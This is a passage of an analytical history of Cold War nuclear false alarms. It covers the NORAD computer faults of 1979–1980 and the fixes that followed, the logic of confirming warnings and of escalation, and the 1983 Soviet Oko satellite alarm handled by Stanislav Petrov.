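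Installing the new checks delayed the main computer's return to full operation by another three months. After the 6 June incident, NORAD had switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This was a sensible way to avoid the fault without understanding it, but the backup could not provide some of the displays that NORAD's officers used to assess an attack in detail.

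The display of outgoing messages was to use lights and sounds to alert two people at NORAD, the systems controller and the missile warning officer, whenever a warning went to SAC or the Pentagon. They could examine the message and tell the recipient if it was false. The display would not have prevented the first false warning on 3 June, but it would have shown NORAD's staff at once what SAC was seeing.

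The new line checks reported only the state of the communications system. They no longer had spaces for missile counts, so a faulty digit could not turn a check into an attack warning. If NORAD sent a message with missile numbers, an alarm sounded in its command post. The disadvantage was that routine checks no longer tested whether the numbers in a real warning would arrive correctly.

GAO described the rule that NORAD's commander must release all outgoing warnings. By itself, this rule would have done little about the faulty chip. Nobody had decided to send a warning on 3 June, and a faulty device can corrupt a message after the commander has approved it. The rule works only together with the other changes, which make it possible to check whether the message that left NORAD is the one somebody released.

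GAO concluded in May 1981 that the changes to procedures, line checks and error checking should prevent false alerts like those of June 1980. It based this on the design, which had been in use for less than a year. The National Security Archive cites the nuclear weapons analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system continued to fail after 1980 but that the failures did not put forces on alert. Checks that caught errors late or a slower reaction by SAC could explain this, but Blair's single general statement does not show which change made the difference.

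### SAC's new instruction

Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack. The new orders were to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors "under most conditions". Hart and Goldwater called this an interim change and did not list the exceptions.

According to NORAD's chronology, which is more exact, SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD had expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or direct sensor data showed an attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes how the Joint Staff went over the interim warning procedures with the commands in a message and a conference call on 12 and 13 June.

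The comparison needed no new equipment. On 3 and 6 June the officers at SAC already had the sensor readings, which showed no missiles, but their instructions had not required them to check them before acting. Of all the changes, requiring the comparison would most clearly have prevented the bomber crews from starting their engines in June, even if every technical check had failed.

Comparing the SAC and NORAD displays gave less protection against a false report of land-based missiles, since SAC still depended on NORAD for the BMEWS radar data. The comparison was a good test of NORAD's computers, but the satellites supplied both NORAD and SAC, so an error in a satellite could appear on both displays. Officers still needed a radar to check for that kind of error.

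### The arithmetic of confirmation

A second channel of information can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If each channel gives a false alarm on a given day with probability q, the chance that both do so on the same day is q². If q is one in a thousand, q² is one in a million.

Now add a common-cause failure with probability c. On a day when the shared fault occurs, both channels are wrong. On any other day, which has probability 1 − c, they are both wrong only by coincidence. The chance of two matching false alarms is therefore about:

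c + (1 − c)q²

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system.

| q, each channel's own errors | c, the shared fault | Chance per day that both are wrong | Average time between such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,700 years |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | About 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | About 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | About 1 in 91,000 | 250 years |

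A shared fault that occurs on only one day in 10,000 makes matching false alarms about a hundred times more likely. Making each channel ten times more reliable, as in the third row, barely reduces that risk, and adding a third channel exposed to the same fault would not help much either. Making the shared fault ten times rarer makes matching false alarms about nine times rarer.

The "infinitesimal" chance that the McDonnell Douglas contractors estimated was in effect q², with c left out.

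The value of c depends on which two channels officers compare. SAC's screen and the Pentagon's screen both received NORAD's data through the same multiplexer, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence of an attack. SAC's new instruction had officers compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. These travelled by different routes, so a fault in the multiplexer could affect only one of them, and c was small.

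Independent channels can still agree by chance. Wright asks what would have happened if American sensors had detected a real Soviet missile at about the time of the computer error. Brown says the Soviet Union was carrying out 50 to 60 test launches a year. If these were spread evenly, the chance of one beginning during the 32 minutes of the 3 June incident was about one in 300. If one had, officers would have lost their best clue, that the sensors had detected nothing, at least until they noticed that the satellites had detected one missile rather than 200, or that it was heading elsewhere.

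Requiring confirmation also raises the risk of not responding to a real attack, because either channel can miss it. If each channel misses one attack in a hundred, and officers act only when both report it, they will fail to act on about two in a hundred. SAC's instruction, as NORAD's chronology describes it, avoided most of this risk. SAC could raise its readiness on either NORAD's considered assessment or direct sensor data, without waiting for both. It could no longer act on an unexamined number from NORAD's computer.

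## Precautionary alerts during false warnings and the danger of escalation

Until June 1980, Strategic Air Command (SAC) alerted its bombers on any sign of a missile attack, because it might have lost them if it had waited for certainty. A precautionary action is a reversible step that forces take on an unconfirmed warning to help them survive, such as starting bomber engines. The step saves aircraft and commanders if the warning is real, but if it is false, the other side may detect the preparations and become alarmed, because its officers cannot see that a faulty screen prompted them.

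### What American forces did

No forces reacted to the brief false warning of 28 May 1980, but the other three had more effect.

| Force | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | About ten took off | None took off | No take-off reported |
| Bombers and tankers | Accounts conflict | Crews started engines | Crews started engines |
| Missile crews | Accounts conflict | Higher alert, according to the press | No alert reported |
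| President's airborne command post | Took off | Taxied, then stopped | Did not move |
| Pacific airborne command post | No take-off reported | Took off | Did not take off |

The Department of Defense told Carter that no SAC aircraft taxied or took off in either June incident. The press report about missile crews appeared in the New York Times on 18 June 1980. The newspaper also reported that submarine crews had received word of the warning. The National Security Archive points out that the Pentagon's fact sheet mentions neither the missile crews nor the submarine crews.

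The accounts of November conflict more seriously. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. A news article archived by News Sniffer cites a New York Times report that missile bases went on "low-level alert". But Brown's memorandum to Carter, which Odom forwarded, states that nobody activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable to the American mission at NATO, gave the allies the same assurance. Pentagon officials had cleared the cable, so it adds little independent support for Brown's account.

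Brown's account is the better evidence, since he was reporting to the President in secret within two weeks of the event. But it doesn't explain why SAC would have held back the bomber alert that its standing orders called for. SAC's officers may have noticed the anomalies just in time to stop it.

### Why the crews could not wait

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast left only four or five minutes, by Odom's estimate during the Mount Hebo call. In that time a bomber crew would have had to reach the aircraft, start the engines, take off and get clear of the explosion.

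Brown explained to Carter in June 1980 that crews had to react this urgently because their bombers were kept on the ground. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Better warning later allowed it to keep them at their bases, but only if crews reacted to every warning, however unlikely. Brown suggested telling the public that starting engines fell far short of the old airborne alert. That is true, although a sudden change in readiness may worry an opponent more than a larger but familiar routine.

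Commanders also risked waiting too long, because a few missiles could destroy their headquarters. The Pacific Command's airborne command post, code-named Blue Eagle, took seven minutes to get into the air on 3 June. The threat assessment conference that day lasted eight minutes, so a crew that waited for its outcome might have left too late.

SAC had partly solved this problem by keeping a communications plane called Looking Glass in the air at all times, in eight-hour shifts (European Stars and Stripes, 1980). The President's aircraft waited on the ground near Washington. When it took off in November 1979, the takeoff protected the aircraft but left behind the President and the Secretary of Defense, whom it was meant to carry.

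Interceptors could not stop ballistic missiles, but they could defend against any bombers that followed. Missiles in silos could not escape an attack. Their crews could only prepare to launch them, so putting missiles on alert was closer to retaliation than putting bombers on alert.

### Who could order each step, and who could undo it

| Step | Who could order it | Was it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
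| Starting bomber engines | SAC's senior controller | Yes. SAC's commander had the engines turned off on 3 June |
| Moving the President's airborne command post to the runway | Its crew, under standing procedures | Yes. The senior watch officer at the Pentagon stopped it there |
| Launching the Pacific airborne command post | Pacific Command | Yes, but it stayed up for about three and a half hours |
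| Launching interceptors | NORAD | Yes. They returned within minutes in November |
| Launching missiles | The President | No |

The senior controller at SAC could start the engines of the whole alert force without asking anyone, but could not order an attack, only pass the order on. *European Stars and Stripes* described a switch that let the controller connect the President's telephone line directly to the line for the bomber and missile crews. According to the National Security Archive, however, the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair wrote of instructions that delegated some authority in advance to senior commanders, who were to wait for confirmation of an attack.

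Air Force leaders had long relied on being able to recall bombers. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* dates from 1958, when the Air Force expected its future radars to give false warnings. The chief of staff did not want to fire missiles on such a warning, because nobody could turn them back. Under a procedure called "Fail Safe", bombers would take off but turn back at a set point unless they received a further order. He thought the Air Force could launch them this way "without the slightest risk should the alert prove to be false".

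But Soviet officers who may have seen American bombers take off do not receive the recall order, and the order does not undo whatever those officers have done in response.

### Was the bomber alert dangerous?

Hart and Goldwater thought the June 1980 alerts were prudent. Bombers had very few minutes to escape, so SAC's commander needed the authority to prepare them early. Starting the engines did not lead automatically to an attack, which would have required many more steps controlled by senior civilian and military leaders. The senators therefore rejected any suggestion that the United States had been close to nuclear war.

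NZPA-Reuter reported that after the first June incident, the Soviet news agency TASS claimed the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes, and that missiles might have been on their way to the Soviet Union several minutes later. This claim leaves out nearly all the steps that still had to happen before a launch, and how quickly officers had recognised the error. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* (1980) said the alert ended before word of it reached Carter or Brown.

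The senators were right about American control over American weapons, but their argument did not cover what the Soviet Union might do. In June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do", according to the National Security Archive. Brown's suggested answers for Carter did not address the question.

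### Brezhnev's message and the American reply

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained about the November alert. His ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered an oral message to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who reported it to Carter on 13 November. Other American records date the delivery to 14 November.

Brezhnev's message, published by the National Security Archive, called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown, meaning the world could be "on the brink of a precipice" without their knowledge. He wanted such errors excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent", a standard no warning system could meet. His complaint that nobody had told Carter was stronger, since Carter himself thought officers should have told him at once.

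In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that Brezhnev's message was the start of a propaganda campaign. NATO was to decide in December whether to deploy new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom expected the Soviet Union to use the false alarm against the plan. He noted that TASS was already making the same points publicly, and he wanted a sharp reply.

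Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, did not want to reply to Brezhnev's message. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside Shulman's argument that there was no reason to burden relations with another protest. Officials kept drafting a reply anyway. Defense officials found a version by Robert Gates much too soft, and the Pentagon produced one that called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

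On 16 November Shulman objected in a memorandum, also published by the National Security Archive. He thought it was not very sensible to search for hidden Soviet motives, because Washington would also worry if it learned that a false alert had sent a dozen Soviet planes into the air. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He asked, "Why do we have to be so gratuitously snotty?" In his own draft, he called the concern understandable, explained that the press accounts were incomplete and agreed that there should be no errors in such matters.

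Vance approved the harsher version by accident. He reportedly disliked it but did not want to reopen the question. On 4 December, three weeks after Brezhnev's message, a State Department official handed the reply to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy. The reply kept the words "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered on 19 December that the reply was unsatisfactory and that a "profound and natural concern" had prompted Brezhnev's message.

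Odom and Shulman may both have been right, since a government can exploit a danger that also frightens it. The timing of later Soviet questions gives Shulman some support. In June 1980, six months after NATO had approved the missiles, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the new false warnings privately with the American ambassador, and Dobrynin raised them with Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie. Muskie replied, much as the Pentagon told the press, that human judgement stood between a false signal and war. His reply did not address the effect of the American alert on Soviet judgement.

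### How a two-sided alert could grow

Suppose the fault of 3 June had occurred during a confrontation between the two countries. Events might have gone like this:

1. SAC's screen shows missiles. Bomber crews start their engines, and command aircraft take off.
2. Soviet intelligence detects the aircraft or a burst of military radio traffic, but not the false display.
3. Soviet officers wonder whether the United States is protecting its forces because it is about to attack. They raise the readiness of their own missiles as a precaution.
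4. American intelligence detects the Soviet measures, which seem to confirm the original warning.
5. American commanders put off the stand-down or take further precautions, and the Soviet side sees those too.

The fourth step is the most dangerous because the other side's reaction to a false warning can look like evidence that the warning is real. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that American officers put the chance of an attack at one in 1,000, and then learn that Soviet forces have raised their alert. If Soviet forces do so in 90% of real attacks and 1% of false warnings, the chance of an attack rises to about one in 12. But if the American alert itself provokes a Soviet alert in 60% of false warnings, the chance rises only to about one in 670. Officers who forgot that Soviet forces might be reacting to them would overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of more than 50.

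The sequence can start only if each side can see the other's measures and relations are tense enough for officers to read those measures as preparation for an attack. The alert must also last long enough for the other side to notice and respond before the forces stand down.

In November the measures were fairly visible. Interceptors left three bases in the United States and Canada, and the President's aircraft took off. In June the bombers only ran their engines on the ground, which would have been harder to detect, although intercepted radio messages might have revealed the alert. Blue Eagle was in the air for hours, but most of that time was part of a routine airborne alert.

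There is no good evidence that Soviet forces saw any of this as it happened. Brezhnev's message followed American press coverage and referred only to "reports". That does not rule out earlier detection, since a government might not reveal what its intelligence services had seen. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, calls the Soviet record fragmentary and dependent on memoirs and interviews, but is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. A large Soviet counter-alert would probably have come to light, though a small one might not have.

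Relations were bad in November 1979, when the American and Soviet governments were arguing over the missiles for Europe, and in June 1980, when Soviet troops were in Afghanistan. But the two countries were not in a direct military confrontation, so officers on both sides had reason to doubt a sudden attack. Wright recounts that William Perry, a senior Pentagon official at the time and later Secretary of Defense, asked what might have happened if the June faults had occurred during the Cuban missile crisis or a war in the Middle East. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks that nervous officials might then have launched bombers, or worse.

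The interceptors launched in November soon returned, but the alert of 3 June lasted longer than the public knew. The Pentagon announced that it had lasted three minutes. The Department of Defense's memorandum to Carter shows that SAC ended it 33 minutes after the first false display, which left ample time for a reaction. The crews had turned off their engines well before then, but they were still sitting in their aircraft.

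The most visible measures were therefore brief, the longest alert was hard to see, and none of them came during a confrontation. Hart and Goldwater's conclusion holds for June 1980, but it depends on those circumstances as well as on the American chain of command. It would be less convincing if the same fault occurred in a crisis, especially if the Soviet Union was itself prepared to launch on warning and had only minutes to interpret what it saw.

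### From November to June

After the November incident, Brown told Carter that the Pentagon was reviewing the rules for launching interceptors and command aircraft. In June no interceptors took off, and the President's aircraft stopped at the runway. The National Security Archive infers that "something had been learned".

There are simpler explanations for both. NORAD's own screens showed a mass raid in November but nothing in June, and *3/6 June False Indications* records that nobody notified NORAD's alert aircraft. The crew of the President's aircraft again began preparing for an emergency launch. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski circulated, the submarine-launched missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display by the time the aircraft reached the runway, and the watch officer told the crew to wait. The new rules may have helped, but June was a poor test of them because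 the officers who controlled these aircraft had much less reason to launch than in November.

Blue Eagle's flight is a clearer failure of restraint. The aircraft took off because the Pentagon had opened a threat assessment conference, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later the Pentagon held no such conference, and neither Blue Eagle nor the President's aircraft moved, but SAC's bomber crews, still under their old orders, reacted again.

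The Joint Chiefs of Staff changed the orders within a week. On 12 June, and again on 27 June, they told commanders not to raise readiness or move forces on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. SAC was adopting this check for its bombers, and the Joint Chiefs' orders extended it to other forces. NORAD's commander also had to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions.

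These orders dealt well with computer faults, since a false number could no longer start the sequence by itself. They offered less protection when the sensors had detected something real. The Soviet training launches of March 1980, for example, had already led American forces to take precautions. Brown told Carter that a few Soviet test launches a year might lead SAC to alert crews or start engines. Sensor data would have confirmed those launches, so officers still had to judge where the missiles were going while their own forces were preparing to leave.

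## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and Soviet command procedures

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at a Soviet satellite control centre reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, agrees that Petrov was right but thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, because Soviet procedure required several more steps between a satellite alarm and a launch.

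The American false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 came from computers while the sensors worked correctly. In the Soviet case, a sensor detected real light and the software misclassified it as missiles.

### The Oko satellites

The Soviet military called its satellite system Oko, an old word for "eye". *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a programme with constant faults in spacecraft and software. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. By the time engineers removed these charges in 1983, 11 of 31 satellites had blown up that way. Despite these faults, the military had put the system on combat duty in 1982.

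The satellites followed long, narrow orbits that ranged from about 600 km to about 39,700 km above the Earth. Near the top of its orbit, high over northern Europe, a satellite could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day. Four satellites were enough for continuous coverage, but the design allowed for nine, so that several could watch the same fields at once. This overlap made sunlight less likely to blind them all together.

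*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) puts the number of satellites in orbit in September 1983 at nine, while Podvig's working paper gives seven, which the launch list in his history supports. The Soviet Union had launched two more satellites earlier that year, but one failed in August and the other never reached its working orbit.

The Oko satellites watched the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space, whereas American warning satellites looked down on the Earth's whole visible face. Oko's grazing view was meant to prevent false alarms from reflected sunlight. Missile exhaust shines brightly at certain infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb, and Forden and colleagues believe that Oko's sensors had a filter that let only those wavelengths through. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds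 had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed most of it.

The disadvantage was a delay in detection, because the air also hid the missile until it had climbed to 10 to 15 km or 30 to 40 km, depending on the wavelength.

### How sunlight could look like missiles

This protection did not work against high clouds because they float above much of the air that would have absorbed the sunlight they reflect. Normally a cloud scatters sunlight in every direction, so only a little reaches any one satellite. But when the Sun, the cloud and the satellite nearly line up, the cloud can act like a mirror. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, explains that mirror-like reflection sends far more light into the sensor, which makes it harder to remove as background.

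According to Forden and colleagues, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the Sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, when the alarm sounded. This alignment was possible because the autumn equinox had just passed. If different clouds reflected sunlight in succession, the computer would have counted each reflection as a new launch. Forden suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system entered service. September 1983 was the first September after the military formally accepted the system in December 1982.

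The positions of the Sun and the satellite can be calculated, but Forden and colleagues call their claim about clouds over Montana a guess. The Soviet investigation supports their explanation, because it reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, also reports that a program meant to filter out reflected sunlight had failed. The explanation is therefore probably right, although nobody has published weather records or satellite data to prove it.

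### Petrov's decision

Petrov knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software, but also regularly worked 12-hour shifts at the control centre.

The computer first reported a single launch. A few minutes later it reported more, eventually five in all, and issued a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But they could also see the pictures coming directly from the satellite, which showed no launches. Petrov told the next command centre up that he considered the alarm false.

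His later accounts give three other reasons for doubt:

- A surprise attack was unlikely, even though relations with the United States were very bad.
- An American attack would not consist of a handful of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles", he said.
- The system was new, and false alarms were known to happen.

Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence at first, because a missile from Montana would have taken about half an hour to arrive and Soviet radars could detect it only during the last 15 minutes or so.

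The pictures were better evidence, but they came from the same satellites as the alarm. They could expose a software error, which was what had happened here, but would have been less help if the telescope had failed.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates how much Petrov could infer from the number of missiles. If the chance of a real attack on a given night was one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 100, any alarm would be a thousand times more likely to be false than real. If 1% of real attacks but 90% of false alarms showed five missiles or fewer, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about one in 90,000. If the computer had instead reported hundreds of missiles, as in the other 99% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms, the chance would have been about one in 100.

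In this example, the system's poor record is the main reason the estimated chance of attack is low. But a one-in-100 chance of nuclear attack is much harder to dismiss than one in 90,000. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false reports. The same reasoning would have misled Petrov if the United States had really fired a few missiles, by accident or in a limited strike.

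### What went up the chain

Petrov probably could not have kept the alert from his superiors, although in Forden's version he refused to pass it on. Podvig writes that the alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, and apparently on through the whole chain to the General Staff in Moscow. Forden and colleagues also consider this possible, because Petrov's account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information.

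Senior officers therefore probably knew of the alarm before they knew what Petrov thought of it. His contribution was to tell them, correctly and under great pressure, that it was false. This took courage, because his crew had just checked the computer and found it working.

A high-level commission investigated and reported to the minister of defence. According to RFE/RL, Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely, then praised him and promised him a reward, which he never received. They later reprimanded him over his paperwork and moved him to another post. Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat because they did not want to admit that the military had rushed a faulty system into service. The scapegoating claim rests on his word, though the commission's finding about the software supports his view that the system was faulty.

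### From the satellite centre to the General Staff

An alarm from the satellites had to pass through four levels of command:

1. The satellite control centre, Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow, received the data and produced the alarm.
2. The command post of the early-warning army, which also received the radar data, added its own assessment.
3. The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces passed the warning on.
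4. The command centre of the General Staff could begin the procedure for retaliation.

The system graded alarms by size, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Officers probably had to confirm smaller alarms before passing them up the chain of command. The largest may have gone to the top automatically, with assessments sent afterwards.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes the equipment used at the top of the Soviet command. Krokus terminals showed the most senior officers the size of an attack and where the warheads would land. The Kazbek communications system had terminals in the offices of the supreme commander, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff, so that they could confer and send orders. Podvig's working paper calls the network Kavkaz and the leaders'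 portable terminals, or "nuclear suitcases", Cheget. He considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a nuclear launch alone.

These descriptions are less reliable than the American records. The 2001 chapter relies on a few public reports and warns that there is almost no information about the command system. Some details may differ from the arrangements in September 1983.

### The preliminary command

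In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue a preliminary command, which connected the links of the command system so that a launch order could reach the missiles. Because this command launched nothing by itself, the leaders could respond to an uncertain warning without making an irreversible decision.

The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack. Podvig writes that this confirmation would normally have been the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they could still decide against it, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

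The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning around 1970 but chose to ride out an attack before retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet missiles in their silos, so Soviet planners expected many to survive. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to retaliate during an attack, but still only after the first explosions.

Geography was another reason. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) estimates that in most of the kinds of attack it compares, the United States would have had confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have detected nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have had confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. These figures are for the forces of 2006, but the Soviet Union had the same problem of radars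 close to the targets they protected.

A mistaken preliminary command would still have been dangerous, because the command removed a physical barrier to launching and authorised at least one reserve command post to order retaliation under certain conditions. If American intelligence had detected the change, analysts might have mistaken it for preparation for an attack.

### The Perimeter system

The reserve command post was connected with Perimeter, a backup system for sending launch orders if an attack had destroyed the normal links. Perimeter used rockets that would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and transmit the order directly to the silos.

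The reserve post could use it only if the leaders had given permission in advance, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the post had lost contact with the leaders.

By all indications, a person still had to give the launch order under Perimeter, though the system is often called the "Dead Hand" on the assumption that it would launch the missiles automatically. Its designers did consider an automatic launch. Under the original plan, the leaders could switch the system on after the first signs of an attack, and it would launch the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a certain time. According to the 2001 chapter, officials rejected this plan because they might not have been able to stop the countdown.

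Perimeter was intended partly to make waiting safer, though it may sound like a machine that would retaliate without the kind of human judgement Petrov exercised. Leaders have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they trust that their forces can retaliate even after the leaders themselves are dead.

### Did one officer prevent a war?

*The Man Who Saved the World*, published by NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, states the popular view that Petrov's decision may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war. For that to be true, his superiors would have had to believe the alarm if he had confirmed it, and Soviet leaders would have had to launch before anything had exploded.

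The table shows the steps that still stood between the alarm and a Soviet launch.

| Step | Would the false alarm have passed it? | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Higher command centres accept the alarm | Possibly, if Petrov had confirmed it | Good. A higher centre had cancelled an earlier false alarm |
| Leaders issue the preliminary command | Possibly | Good. Both Podvig's paper and the 2001 chapter describe it |
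| Radars confirm the launches | No. There were no missiles to detect | Moderate. The 2001 chapter describes it |
| Nuclear explosions occur on Soviet territory | No | Moderate. Podvig's paper describes it, but the 2001 chapter differs |
| Leaders order a launch | Very unlikely without the two steps above | Good |

The main disagreement is about the fourth step. The 2001 chapter lists launch on warning as the main Soviet option, which would mean leaders did not have to wait for explosions. Podvig later rejected this, writing in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) that the Soviet Union never considered launch on warning its primary option. His 2025 paper adds the rule that leaders had to wait for explosions.

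But even the 2001 chapter does not support the popular view, because on either account the satellite alarm alone was not enough for a launch order. The chapter describes a system in which the supreme commander could order a launch only after a "missile attack" signal, which the early-warning system sent only after radars had confirmed the satellites' report. Sunlight on clouds could not have produced that confirmation, because it cannot cause a radar echo.

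These barriers had limits. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander and the minister of defence could together have had the signal generated by hand, and Podvig accepts that the system was technically capable of launch on warning. Soviet planners had also designed the radar network to detect a massive attack, so a lack of radar echoes could not have completely ruled out five missiles. But planners saw no need to respond quickly to so small an attack, because most of their forces would have survived it.

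Earlier false alarms are the best evidence of what senior officers would have done. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran the live computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to demonstrate the system to a visiting Communist Party official. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system treated calibration data showing the path of an American missile as a real missile. Neither event led anyone to begin the retaliation procedure.

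The Chinese case resembles NORAD's accident with exercise data, which happened 22 months later. It shows that a false attack warning could reach the top of the Soviet system and go no further. The comparison with 1983 is imperfect because an officer who telephoned the radar site could have quickly learned that a demonstration was under way, while during the 1983 alarm nobody yet knew the cause.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised that the order was a mistake. Like Petrov, these officers were willing to doubt their equipment, which makes it more likely that someone above him would also have questioned the 1983 alarm.

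Podvig's reading is therefore more convincing. Its main weakness is the lack of documents. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but the record is fragmentary and might not contain such evidence even if the Staff had considered it. Petrov's report also reached the higher centres quickly, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it.

If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the worst likely result would have been a preliminary command, not a launch. That would still have been serious in the autumn of 1983, because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Soviet leaders also feared that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise planned for later that autumn, might be cover for a real attack.

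### What the Soviet Union changed

The best-supported change is to the software. The commission had traced the alarm to the way the software handled sunlight, so a fix would be expected, and Forden and colleagues write that engineers later modified both hardware and software to filter out such rare events. They do not describe the new software, say when it was ready, or give test results.

In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. By May it was over the Atlantic and could watch the American missile fields all day. Its purpose is less certain, but Forden and colleagues infer that it was meant to provide a second viewing angle, so that sunlight would not trigger false alarms in both kinds of satellite at once.

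Podvig's history of the system weakens that inference, because the plan to use this orbital position predated the alarm. The Soviet Union registered the position in 1981 and originally planned to start using it in 1982. Apart from addressing the sunlight problem, the new satellite could also keep watch if several of the unreliable older satellites failed. The alarm may still have hastened the launch.

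Whatever the motive, the new satellite provided a useful second angle. It viewed the missile fields as close to the Earth's edge as the others did, but from a different direction, so the Sun would line up with it at different times. Sunlight could still cause false detections, but rarely at the same moment as on a satellite over northern Europe. This protection lapsed for about a year from December 1986, when no working satellite occupied the position.

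A second satellite gives weaker confirmation than a radar because both satellites detect infrared light, so agreement between them is not dual phenomenology. The Soviet satellites also sent their data to the same control centre for processing, and a fault in its software could have affected both reports. After a fire at that centre, Serpukhov-15, in May 2001, Russia lost contact with all four of its working warning satellites.

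Other improvements had little to do with the alarm. Satellites launched after 1985 lasted about 40 months on average, twice as long as those launched shortly before. By June 1987 the Soviet Union had a full set of nine working satellites in elliptical orbits, so their coverage overlapped more. A second generation, able to detect missiles against the Earth's surface as well as against space, first flew in 1991, but the government had ordered its development in September 1979, mainly to detect launches from submarines.

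There is no good evidence that the Soviet military changed its rules for duty officers. SAC adopted a new instruction after June 1980, but neither Podvig nor Forden and colleagues describe a similar one at Serpukhov-15, such as a requirement to wait for confirmation from a second satellite or a radar before declaring an attack. The military may have issued one in secret.

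## Training warning crews against complacency and overreaction

Even with better equipment and stricter instructions, officers had only a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real. In June 1980 they correctly rejected false data, but Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. The senators wondered whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the false data.

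They wrote that a checklist would be very useful in an attack because the pressure would be so great. But they also asked, without answering, whether checklists could cover every scenario and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their own judgement.

Marshall Shulman complained in November 1979 of complacency about false alerts. Twelve days later Vance (1979), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, assured NATO allies that the procedures for evaluating the warning had been "effective, fast and correct". Vance was right that the officers had reached the correct answer, but Shulman's concern was also reasonable, because a long run of false warnings may lead people to expect that the next one will be false too.

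### Hits, misses and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. For a warning crew, a hit is a real attack it recognises, and a miss is one it fails to recognise. A false alarm is a harmless event the crew mistakes for an attack, and a correct rejection is one it dismisses.

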